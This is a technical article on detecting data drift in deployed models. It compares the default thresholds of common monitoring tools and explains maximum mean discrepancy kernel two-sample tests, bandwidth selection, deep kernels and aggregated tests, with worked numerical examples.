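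By default, Evidently declares drift in the whole dataset when at least half the columns have drifted, and it does not correct for the number of columns. For 30 independent features tested at 0.05, the chance that 15 or more tests reject by accident is about two in a trillion, so the rule almost never raises a false alarm. But it also misses a serious change in 14 features, or a single broken one. A rule of five or more features would have a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% if the features were independent. These figures don't hold when features are strongly correlated, because correlated features raise false alarms together. Thirty copies of one feature would falsely trigger either rule 5% of the time.

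NannyML uses the Jensen–Shannon distance for all columns (Nuyttens, *Source code for nannyml.drift.univariate.calculator*). An earlier version had a fixed threshold of 0.1, but the current one calculates the threshold from the reference data (NannyML, *Thresholds*). It divides the reference data into chunks, such as weeks, and computes each chunk's distance from the whole reference. It then raises an alarm when a new chunk's distance exceeds the mean of these distances by more than three standard deviations. Because the chunks are periods of real operation, the threshold allows for ordinary variation between them.

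If the distances are normally distributed, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% per feature, rather than 0.1%, because the mean and standard deviation are estimated from only ten reference chunks. With 30 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm per window is roughly 30%. Each reference chunk is also part of the reference it is compared with, so its distance is a little too small and the threshold a little too low.

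Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, calibrated distances similarly. They drew 20 random batches of 5,000 images from the reference and divided every later distance by the average distance for these batches. Images from two hospitals with different scanners had Wasserstein distances about 25 times that average. But random batches capture only sampling noise, so ordinary variation over time could also give a ratio well above 1.

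TensorFlow Data Validation, Google's open-source library for checking training and production data, measures change in numerical features with an approximate Jensen–Shannon divergence. For categorical features it uses the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any one category's share, which is 0.05 for the cameras. Users set the threshold themselves, and according to TensorFlow's documentation, finding a good one takes domain knowledge and experimentation.

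The generally available version of Google Cloud's monitor uses the same library, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* gives a default threshold of 0.3 for every feature. *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* gives the same default for Google's BigQuery database. This threshold is very insensitive. Under L-infinity, a group of patients could grow from 10% to 39% of cases without triggering an alarm. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of a normal feature would have to move by at least 1.4 standard deviations to trigger one.

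The newer version of the monitor, still in preview, has no default alert threshold in its API. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* sets thresholds of 0.001 and 0.002. With 500 cases in each sample and ten equally filled bins, the 0.002 threshold for numerical features would trigger an alarm on an unchanged feature more than 90% of the time.

| Tool | Numerical features | Categorical features | Default alarm for a feature |
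|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently AI, up to 1,000 reference rows | KS test | Chi-squared test | p-value of 0.05 or less |
| Evidently AI, more than 1,000 | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Distance of 0.1 or more |
| NannyML | Jensen–Shannon distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | More than 3 standard deviations above the mean of the reference chunks |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | L-infinity distance | Set by the user |
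| Google Cloud, version 1 | Jensen–Shannon divergence | L-infinity distance | Distance above 0.3 |

None of these defaults corrects for the number of features, though some tools do. According to the DataEval toolkit's *Drift Detection*, an older release tests each feature at 0.05 and applies a Bonferroni correction by default, with a false-discovery-rate correction as an option.

Single-feature tests can also miss a rise in missing values. Evidently and NannyML both drop missing values before comparing distributions, so if a laboratory stops reporting half of its glucose results, the distribution of the remaining half may look normal. Evidently AI recommends a separate test on the share of missing values.

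### Changes that no single feature shows

Two features can each keep exactly the same distribution while the relation between them changes. Take 500 patients a side, with two recorded features, age group and insulin use:

| Patients | Reference | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Older, on insulin | 200 | 50 |
| Older, not on insulin | 50 | 200 |
| Younger, on insulin | 50 | 200 |
| Younger, not on insulin | 200 | 50 |

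Both samples have 250 older patients and 250 patients on insulin. For each feature alone, the chi-squared statistic and every distance are exactly zero. A chi-squared test on the four combinations of age and insulin use gives 360, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8. A larger sample or a looser threshold would not help the single-feature tests, because the distributions they compare are identical.

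The same happens with numerical features. NannyML's *Multivariate Drift Detection* uses a synthetic dataset in which the correlation between two features changes from positive to negative, and its single-feature methods do not detect the change. A faulty database join could cause a similar shift by attaching each patient's laboratory results to someone else's record. Every column would keep its distribution, but the results would no longer be related to the rest of the record. A model that relies on those relations could fail badly.

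Adding features built from existing ones, such as sums of pairs, can reveal some of these changes. Suppose two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation goes from 0.8 to −0.8. The variance of their sum falls from 3.6 to 0.4, and the KS statistic for the sum is about 0.24, well above the thresholds for 500 cases. But thirty features have 435 such pairs, and testing all the pairs along with the original features raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.14. Even then, a change involving three features may leave every pair unchanged. Detecting such changes without testing every combination requires a statistic that compares whole records, such as the maximum mean discrepancy.

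## Running a kernel test with maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two observations are. If two samples come from the same distribution, observations are on average as similar across the samples as within them. If the distributions differ, similarity within the samples tends to be higher.

For the patients classified by age group and insulin use, let the kernel be 1 if two patients match on both features and 0 otherwise. Two reference patients match with probability 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.34, and so do two patients from the window. A reference patient and a window patient match with probability 4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16. The squared MMD adds the two within-sample averages and subtracts twice the average across samples, which gives 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.32 = 0.36, even though every single-feature distance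 for these patients was zero.

For numerical data a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). It equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. For any kernel,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over such draws.

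### Two definitions of the same distance

The name comes from a different definition, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, take as their starting point. Choose a class F of functions that turn an observation into a number. The MMD is the largest difference in means that any function in the class achieves:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of (E[f(x)] − E[f(y)])

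The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the largest difference (strictly, the supremum) between the means of f under each, over all functions f in a class F. F must be neither too small nor too large. If F contains only multiples of f(x) = x up to some limit, the MMD compares only means. If F contains every bounded continuous function, some very irregular function will separate any two finite samples, even two from the same distribution. Two statistics from the single-feature tests also fit this definition. The MMD is the KS statistic when F contains the functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1, and the Wasserstein distance when F contains the functions whose slope stays between −1 and 1.

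A kernel defines a class between those extremes. Each kernel has a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, made of weighted sums of kernels centred at different points and the limits of such sums. F is the set of functions in that space with norm at most 1. With a Gaussian kernel these functions are smooth, because a function that changes quickly has a large norm.

The function that attains the maximum, called the witness function, is proportional at any point t to the average similarity of t to draws from P minus its average similarity to draws from Q. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian P and a Laplace Q with the same mean and variance. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

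We can see why the two definitions agree by representing each observation x as a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many entries, such that the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) is k(x, y). The mean embeddings μ_P and μ_Q are the averages of φ(x) over P and Q. For any f in the space, the mean of f(x) under P is the inner product of f and μ_P, so the difference in means between P and Q is the inner product of f and μ_P − μ_Q. Among functions of norm 1, this is largest when f points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, and the maximum is the length ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. The MMD is therefore the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring this distance and expanding gives the three average similarities.

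### Characteristic kernels

With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, the squared MMD is the squared difference in means, so it is zero for any two distributions with the same mean. A polynomial kernel of degree two also compares variances but misses differences in tail weight. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that the MMD is zero only if P = Q. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic.

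Gretton and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian and similar kernels on a closed, bounded region, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical. If the MMD is zero, every function in the kernel's space has the same mean under P and Q. Functions in this space can approximate any continuous function to within any ε > 0, so the means of a continuous function under P and Q differ by at most 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, the means must be equal. Two distributions that give every continuous function the same mean are identical. Others have extended the result to unbounded numerical data.

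This property concerns the distributions themselves, and a finite sample may still contain no evidence that they differ. Suppose someone draws a million images from P as a fixed pool, and Q draws at random from that pool. Q differs from P because it can produce only those million images. But about 60% of windows of 1,000 images from Q will contain no repeats, and a window without repeats is a sample from P. No test can reliably detect this change with 1,000 images, whatever the kernel.

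### The estimate, worked by hand

Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared MMD without bias by averaging the kernel over pairs of different observations:

MMD²ᵤ = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j because including each observation's similarity to itself would inflate the within-sample averages.

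Take the reference sample 0, 1, 2, 3, the window 4, 5, 6, 7, and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, so that k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The kernel depends only on the distance between two values, so we need only count the pairs at each distance:

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel value | 0.6065 | 0.1353 | 0.0111 | 0.0003 | below 0.00001 |
| Pairs within each sample | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
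| Pairs across the samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Within each sample the six kernel values add up to 2.101, an average of 0.350. Across the samples the 16 values add up to 0.912, an average of 0.057. The estimate is 0.350 + 0.350 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.586.

Whether 0.586 is large depends on the values that reshuffling produces. Of the 70 ways to split the eight numbers into two groups of four, only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.586. The next highest value is 0.367, for 1, 2, 3, 4 against 0, 5, 6, 7. The exact permutation p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level. Swapping the groups never changes the value, so 0.029 is also the smallest p-value that two samples of four can give.

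The unbiased estimate can be negative. It is −0.40 for the samples 0, 2, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 5, 7, where each number's nearest neighbours are in the other sample. The biased version, which keeps the self-similarities and divides by n² and m², is never negative. In the worked example it is 0.911. When the samples are the same size and the kernel is Gaussian, both versions rank the reshuffles in the same order, so they give the same p-value.

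The energy distance replaces similarity with distance. It is twice the average distance between the two samples minus the average distance within each, here 8 − 1.67 − 1.67 = 4.67, and the permutation p-value is again 2/70. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) note in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* that this is twice the squared MMD for the kernel ½(‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖), so an energy test is an MMD test with a particular kernel that has no bandwidth to choose.

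### Why the threshold comes from permutation

When P ≠ Q, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. When P = Q, the leading, normal part of its variation vanishes, and the estimate multiplied by n + m converges to an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution P, so no single table of critical values works for every dataset, unlike the KS formula for continuous features.

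Gretton and colleagues also derive thresholds that hold for every distribution. For samples of equal size n and a kernel with values between 0 and K, one of their tests rejects when the biased MMD (the square root of the biased estimate) reaches

√(2K/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

With a Gaussian kernel, 500 observations per sample and α = 0.05, the formula gives a threshold of 0.218. If one normally distributed feature shifts by half a standard deviation, and the bandwidth equals that standard deviation, the true MMD is 0.217, so the test would miss the shift about half the time. A permutation threshold would be about 0.07. With fewer than 12 observations per sample, the formula's threshold exceeds √2, the largest value the biased MMD can take, so the test can never reject.

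Their experiments show the same weakness. On gene-activity measurements from normal and tumour tissue, with 25 samples of each and 12,600 measurements per sample, the test with the general threshold missed the difference in every repetition. With the same kernel and a threshold set by resampling the pooled data, the test missed it in 1% of repetitions.

A permutation test requires computing the kernel values only once. The analyst puts them in a matrix K with a row and a column for each of the n + m observations. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) gives the biased estimate as ℓᵀKℓ, where ℓ is a vector with weight 1/n for each reference observation and −1/m for each window observation. Each reshuffle only reorders the entries of ℓ.

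### The quadratic cost and cheaper versions

The matrix has (n + m)² entries, so ten times as many observations require a hundred times the memory and computation. With 1,000 observations per sample it has 4 million entries, which an ordinary computer handles easily. With 10,000 per sample it has 400 million, which take up 3.2 gigabytes at the usual precision, and every reshuffle has to go through all of them.

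The linear-time estimate of Gretton and colleagues uses each observation once. It takes two reference observations and two window observations at a time, computes

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

and averages h over all such groups of four. The groups are independent, so the average is approximately normal and needs no reshuffling. The price is a much noisier estimate. In the worked example it uses 8 of the 28 kernel values and gives 1.20 instead of 0.586, because taking the numbers in order pairs each one with its neighbour. The same would happen to a clinic that processed photographs in order of arrival, if consecutive photographs resembled each other.

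Block estimates are a compromise. They divide the data into blocks, compute the full estimate in each block, and average the results. If the blocks grow more slowly than the sample, the average is again approximately normal when nothing has changed. With 10,000 observations per sample, the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Kernel values computed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | 200 million | Permutation |
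| Blocks of 100 per sample | 2 million | Normal |
| Linear-time | 20,000 | Normal |

Gretton and colleagues compared the full and linear-time tests on four datasets. On three of them, the linear-time test needed far less computation to reach a given rate of missed differences, but many more observations. On one of these, the census data, it still missed some differences even with the largest sample. They recommend the full test for small datasets and the linear-time test for large ones. A monitor usually has few recent images and plenty of computing time, which favours the full test.

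Random Fourier features reduce computation without discarding observations. A Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(w·(x − y)) over random frequencies w from a normal distribution. The analyst can therefore draw, say, 500 frequencies and replace each observation with the cosine and sine of w·x at each frequency. The squared distance between the two samples' average vectors then approximates the biased MMD² in time proportional to n + m. With finitely many frequencies, the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, so the test cannot detect some changes. The permutation test remains valid because the analyst draws the frequencies without knowing which sample each observation came from. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) instead uses the Nyström method, which approximates the mean embeddings from a small subset of the observations. It also sets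 the threshold by permutation.

### The martingale test

Chatterjee and Ramdas's test still takes quadratic time but needs no reshuffling. It pairs each reference observation with a window observation. For each pair in turn, it estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs alone, then measures how far that function separates the two members of the new pair. If P = Q, the two members are interchangeable, so the expected separation is zero whatever the earlier pairs were. The running total of these separations is then a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and under mild conditions it is approximately normal after scaling.

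In symbols, let h(i, j) be the quantity h for pairs i and j, and let aᵢ = (1/i) Σ h(i, j), summing over the earlier pairs j < i. The statistic is

η = Σ aᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ²)

and the test rejects at the 0.05 level when η exceeds 1.645. For the worked example, in the order given, the terms are 0.601, 0.446 and 0.188. Their sum is 1.235 and the denominator is 0.772, so η = 1.60 and the test narrowly fails to reject, although four pairs are too few for the normal approximation to mean much. Another ordering of the same eight numbers would give a different η.

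The martingale version uses the same values of h as the ordinary estimate but gives more weight to the early pairs instead of weighting all pairs equally, which reduces its power somewhat. When P ≠ Q, the variance of the martingale statistic in large samples is 5/4 that of the ordinary estimate, so its standard deviation is 12% larger. In simulations with normal data in 10 to 100 dimensions, Chatterjee and Ramdas found that the martingale test had slightly less power than the ordinary test with 200 reshuffles, and much more than the linear-time and block tests.

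The 12% understates the loss for small changes, because detecting them depends on the noise when nothing has changed. By the two formulas, the martingale statistic's standard deviation under the null is about 1.5 times the ordinary estimate's with 200 observations per sample, and about twice with 10,000. Chatterjee and Ramdas compared samples from two sets of handwritten digits, with increasing overlap between the sets. The martingale statistic lost power faster than the ordinary one as the overlap grew, even with both thresholds set by permutation.

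The martingale test held its false-alarm rate even with ten observations per sample, where the block test did not. Its proof assumes a bandwidth chosen without looking at the data, but in experiments the null distribution stayed close to normal with a bandwidth set from the data. For monitoring, a greater drawback is that the test pairs each new observation with a reference one, so with a window of 200 images it can use only 200 reference images, whereas a permutation test can use thousands. Testing a window that small takes little computation anyway, so the martingale test is most useful when both samples contain many thousands of observations.

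### Testing whether two distributions are close enough

The equivalence tests of Liu and Gandy find P and Q close when there is enough evidence that the MMD is below the margin θ. The normal version of the test treats the estimated MMD² as normally distributed around θ². As θ approaches zero, the distribution of the estimate approaches the non-normal one that holds when P = Q. The approximation then fails, so at small margins this version too often finds P and Q close when they are not.

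The resampling version uses the triangle inequality. The distance from P to Q is at most the sum of the distances from P to the reference sample, from the reference sample to the window, and from the window to Q. The first and last distances are sampling errors, so if the true MMD is at least θ, θ minus the observed MMD is at most their sum. The test estimates how large this sum can be by redrawing each sample from itself with replacement many times and measuring how far the redrawn samples lie from the originals. It declares closeness only if θ minus the observed MMD exceeds the 95th percentile of the estimated sums. The test has lower power because the triangle inequality allows for the worst case.

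The scale of an MMD, and so of the margin θ, is arbitrary, because multiplying the kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*). The MMD also depends on the bandwidth. A shift of half a standard deviation in one normal feature gives an MMD of 0.217 with a bandwidth of one standard deviation, but only 0.049 with a bandwidth of ten. A margin therefore has meaning only for a fixed kernel, bandwidth and representation. If the monitor recomputes the bandwidth for every window, the same θ will tolerate different changes each time.

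One way to set θ is to decide on the largest tolerable change, simulate it on reference data, and compute its MMD with the monitor's kernel. Liu and Gandy avoid this decision by choosing θ just large enough to guarantee, say, 80% power to declare closeness when P = Q. They tested this margin in an experiment that compared images of the digit 1 with mixtures of 1s and 3s. The resampling test controlled its error rate and declared closeness almost every time the two distributions were identical, while the normal version falsely declared closeness too often.

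But a margin chosen this way depends on the sample size, not on what a clinic can tolerate. For one normal feature and a bandwidth of one standard deviation, 500 observations per sample give a θ of about 0.15, which corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation. With 50 per sample, θ is about 0.47, so the test could certify a window as "close" even if its mean had moved by a full standard deviation. It is safer to set θ from the tolerable change and then collect enough images for the test to have useful power.

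## Choosing the kernel

A permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate with any kernel the analyst fixes in advance, but the kernel strongly affects which changes the test can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, detection depends heavily on the bandwidth σ.

### Coarse changes and fine ones

Suppose a test compares 500 reference photographs with 500 recent ones on a single feature, average brightness, scaled so that the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one possible change, the mean moves by 0.2. In another, a tenth of the recent photographs come from a new camera whose automatic exposure keeps their brightness close to the reference mean, with a standard deviation of 0.02. This narrow cluster leaves the overall mean unchanged and lowers the standard deviation by only 5%.

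If nothing has changed, the estimate of MMD² fluctuates around zero, and a test at the 0.05 level rejects when the estimate exceeds roughly 1.6 to 2 standard deviations of that fluctuation. Here is the true MMD² for each change, divided by that standard deviation:

| Bandwidth σ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moved by 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| New narrow cluster | 9.3 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

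With σ = 4, the differences in brightness between almost all the photographs are small compared with σ. The Gaussian kernel is then approximately 1 − (x − y)²/(2σ²), and the MMD reduces to a difference in means. The test detects the moved mean about as well as a test of means would, but it barely detects the cluster. With σ = 0.05, only pairs of photographs with nearly equal brightness contribute. The cluster produces many such pairs, while a small move of the mean barely changes their number. The bandwidth of 0.25 has some power against both changes but isn't the best choice for either.

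### The median heuristic

The usual default is the median heuristic, used by Gretton and colleagues, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of observations in the pooled sample. In the brightness example this distance is about 0.95, so the column for σ = 1 applies. The test would detect the moved mean but usually miss the cluster.

The median heuristic uses the test data to choose the kernel, but this does not break the false-alarm guarantee. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) explains that the median depends on the pooled observations but not on which sample each came from, so it is the same for every reshuffle and the permutation test remains valid. The same argument covers anything learned from the pooled data without the sample labels, including an autoencoder trained on all the images. Strictly, it does not cover the median distance within the reference sample alone,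 unless that median is computed from reference images outside the test.

The median heuristic fails when the change happens on a much smaller scale than the overall spread of the data. Biggs and colleagues built an example from four round clusters centred at (±20, ±20), each with standard deviation 1, and changed the standard deviation of one cluster. Half of all pairs of points lie in neighbouring clusters about 40 apart, so the heuristic gives a bandwidth of about 40, but a bandwidth near 1 would suit the change better. Photographs from four very different cameras could have the same structure. If one camera became less consistent, a test with the median bandwidth would probably miss it.

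For embeddings and other inputs with many dimensions the heuristic has a further weakness, because all the pairwise distances become similar.

### Matching the bandwidth to the change

If the analyst knows the scale of the expected change, a better bandwidth is available. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, starts from tests that compare moments, such as means, variances and averages of higher powers. Suppose that the data lie within a region of radius 1, and that a new feature of size ε contains a fraction f of them. Kaleche proves that a test based on polynomials needs a degree of at least

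N = ln(1/f)/(2ε)

to establish that the feature is there. For a tenth of the data and ε = 0.05, that is degree 23, far beyond means and variances. The cost depends mostly on how fine the feature is, since f enters only through its logarithm. This is a lower bound, so a test of that degree may still fail, and it applies only to polynomial tests. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel is not one of them.

The analysis suggests a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth close to ε. Kaleche tested this rule on windows of 200 text embeddings, replacing a small share of each window with a blob of known radius and trying 24 bandwidths. Across 26 runs, the median best bandwidth was 1.12 times the radius, and the middle half of the runs fell between 1.01 and 1.52. In the brightness example, the best bandwidth for the cluster is about 0.03, or 1.5 times its standard deviation, which agrees reasonably well with the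 rule.

The runs ranged from 0.65 to 4.07, however. Detection often peaked at two bandwidths, one near the blob's radius and one near the median distance of the whole window, and chance decided which peak was higher. The evidence also comes from a single preprint by an independent researcher, who used artificial blobs. Applying the rule requires an estimate of ε, which Kaleche obtained by comparing altered windows with healthy ones. That estimate was 1.6 to 3 times too large, and halving it gave a usable bandwidth partly because the two errors offset each other. The comparison also uses the sample labels, so a monitor would have to make it on data held out from the test.

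### Selecting a kernel by estimated power

Without a known scale, one can let the data choose. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, use a criterion from earlier work by Sutherland and others. When P ≠ Q, the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal around the true value, with standard deviation σ₁/√n, where n is the size of each sample and σ₁ depends on the kernel and both distributions. If the test rejects when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, its power is approximately

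Φ(√n · MMD²/σ₁ − r/(√n · σ₁))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Quadrupling n doubles the first term and halves the second, so in large samples the first term dominates. The best kernel is then the one that maximises

J = MMD²/σ₁

Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake, because doubling every kernel value doubles MMD² without changing the test. J is a large-sample criterion, and the second term it omits can matter when samples are small.

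The analyst has to estimate J, and doing so can break the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose someone computes J for many kernels on the two samples, picks the kernel with the highest value, and runs a permutation test with it on the same samples. Even if nothing has changed, the chosen kernel is the one under which these particular samples happen to differ most. It was not chosen to separate the reshuffled samples, so the real grouping ranks too high among them. If ten kernels gave independent results, picking the best would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 40%. A neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters could find a difference between almost any two samples. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) reports that this test rejects far too often, and *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) includes it in its experiments as a "naive" baseline that uses the wrong null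 distribution.

Choosing the kernel again for every reshuffle would restore the test's guarantee on false positives, but if the kernel uses a neural network, that takes hundreds of training runs. The standard remedy is to split each sample, select the kernel on one part, and run the permutation test only on the other. The kernel then doesn't depend on the test data, so the guarantee holds no matter how the analyst chose it.

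Splitting the data reduces the test's power. The chance fluctuation of the MMD² estimate is inversely proportional to n, so halving the samples in the brightness example would halve every number in the table. The moved mean with σ = 1 would go from 5.0 to 2.5, not far above the threshold. The training part can't be too small either, because the selected kernel would then fit noise in the training data. Liu and colleagues show that the best number of training observations grows more slowly than the total, so the share needed for training falls as the data accumulate.

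### Deep kernels

A Gaussian kernel depends only on the difference between two observations, so it behaves identically everywhere in the data. That is a handicap when the change takes different forms in different places. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with nine clusters that are round in one sample and stretched in a different way at each location in the other. No single bandwidth suits all nine. Their answer was the deep kernel, in which a neural network φ first turns each observation into a vector of features:

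k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

Here κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 (not the size of a feature, as in Kaleche's law). The ε term keeps the whole kernel characteristic, so it can still distinguish two different distributions even if the network maps them to the same features. The factor q stops the kernel from treating very distant inputs as similar.

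Training and testing go as follows:

1. Split the reference sample and the window into a training part and a test part.
2. Draw a small batch from each training part, and compute the estimated MMD² and its estimated standard deviation, with a tiny constant added to the variance for stability.
3. Adjust the network's weights, ε and both bandwidths by a gradient step that increases the ratio of the two, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
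4. Freeze the kernel and run an ordinary permutation test on the test parts.

The published algorithm leaves out the 1 that Phipson and Smyth add to the p-value, so an implementation should put it back.

In 2020 this was a clear advance on images. The table gives the share of runs in which the test rejected at the 0.05 level, for a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth maximised estimated J and for the deep kernel:

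| Comparison | Observations per sample | Gaussian | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated digits | 200 | 19% | 56% |
| Real and computer-generated digits | 400 | 36% | 99.6% |
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 38% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 1,021 | 32% | 74% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,021 photographs collected as a fresh test set for CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset. Liu and colleagues trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on another 1,021. The network gave almost no improvement on the particle data, where each observation has only four numbers.

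Test power depended on the training criterion as well as the network. Averaged over four datasets, the same deep kernel had 60% power when trained as a classifier, 65% when trained to maximise MMD², and 76% when trained to maximise J. Researchers still dispute whether deep kernels beat classifier-based tests in general.

### Many kernels on all the data

Later work has focused on avoiding the data split. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* selects the kernel and runs the test on the same data, correcting the null distribution for the selection, but Biggs and colleagues report that this test has low power in practice. Two other methods have done better, and both test with a collection of kernels.

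The first is MMDAgg, from *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021). It runs one MMD test for each kernel on the full samples and rejects if any of these tests rejects. Each test must use a stricter level than alpha to keep the overall false-alarm rate at alpha. The analyst gives the kernels weights that sum to at most 1, and the method tests each kernel at its weight times a shared factor u. It uses one set of reshuffles to find each kernel's threshold for any u, and a second set to estimate how often at least one kernel's statistic would exceed its threshold by chance. It then searches for the largest u that keeps this rate at or below alpha.

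With ten equally weighted kernels, a Bonferroni correction would test each at 0.005. MMDAgg can usually test each at a higher level, because neighbouring bandwidths give similar results and tend to raise false alarms together. The permutation test for the largest of 30 KS statistics has the same advantage. MMDAgg needs a second set of reshuffles to do this. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMDAgg as a benchmark with 1,999 reshuffles in each set.

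MMD-FUSE, the method of Biggs and colleagues, combines the kernels into one number before any testing. With r equally weighted kernels, the statistic is

FUSE = (1/λ) ln[(1/r) Σ exp(λ · MMD²ᵢ/√Nᵢ)]

where MMD²ᵢ is the estimate under kernel i. Nᵢ is the sum of squared kernel values over all pairs in the pooled data, divided by n(n − 1), and it puts kernels with different scales on the same footing. The formula is a soft maximum. If three kernels give normalised values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.020, and λ is 500, the result is 0.018, close to the largest. If all three give 0.020, the result is 0.020, so agreement between kernels counts in favour of an alarm. Biggs and colleagues set λ to about n.

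FUSE keeps its level through a single ordinary permutation test. The test recomputes the whole statistic for each reshuffle, including the soft maximum over kernels, so the reshuffled samples benefit from selection as much as the real ones do. The naive procedure omits this step. The bandwidths and the Nᵢ depend only on the pooled data, so the test computes them only once. A plain maximum over kernels would also be valid, but with a very flexible set of kernels it could be large for every reshuffle, making a real change hard to detect.

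Biggs and colleagues use Gaussian and Laplace kernels and found that ten bandwidths for each were enough. The bandwidths are evenly spaced from half the 5% quantile of the pairwise distances to twice the 95% quantile. In the brightness example they would run from about 0.04 to 5.5, and the smallest is narrow enough to detect the cluster. A far narrower cluster could still go undetected. Adding kernels reduces sensitivity only mildly, because in their power guarantee the smallest detectable MMD² grows only with ln r, where r is the number of kernels, even when just one of them is useful.

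On synthetic data and galaxy photographs, MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg had the highest power of the tests compared, and MMD-FUSE was the faster of the two. But when the second sample included photographs of a galaxy shape absent from the first (a subgroup shift), the deep kernel overtook both as the number of images grew.

On CIFAR-10.1, FUSE rejected in 94% of runs, MMDAgg in 88%, the deep kernel in 74% and an MMD test with the median bandwidth in 68%. The median test did better than the optimised Gaussian kernel of Liu and colleagues (32%), probably in large part because it used all 2,021 images from each set for testing rather than setting some aside for training. The comparison is rough, however, because the figures for the deep kernel and the optimised Gaussian are identical to those in the 2020 paper. The tests without splitting also received the same 2,021 CIFAR-10.1 images in every run, so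 their rejection rates show how the result varies with the CIFAR-10 images drawn, for one fixed set of new photographs.

*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) extends the idea by aggregating kernels in a way that is efficient to compute, but its guarantees are for large samples, so it is less suitable for small windows. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) applies the soft maximum of FUSE to a normalised MMD.

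### Tests built on density ratios

Every test so far measures change with some form of MMD, which responds best to smooth differences. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, use a kernel for a different purpose, to estimate the density ratio, meaning how much more probable each input is under P than under Q. An f-divergence summarises that ratio:

D(P‖Q) = E[f(p(y)/q(y))]

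where p and q are the densities, y is a draw from Q, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the distributions are equal, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Different choices of f emphasise different departures from 1. The Hockey-Stick divergence, with f(t) = max(t − γ, 0), ignores every region where the ratio is below γ. Let P be the recent photographs and Q the reference, and set γ = 2. The divergence is then about 0.06 for the narrow cluster, which makes brightness near the average almost six times as common as before. For the moved mean it is below 0.0001.

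Their estimate of the ratio has a closed formula, with a regularisation parameter that keeps the estimate from fitting noise. They estimate the ratio on one part of the data, then use it to estimate the divergence on another part. They set the threshold with a permutation test. To choose the bandwidth and the regularisation parameter, they combine several settings using an approach like FUSE's. Another version, f-Agg, combines several divergences using an approach like MMDAgg's.

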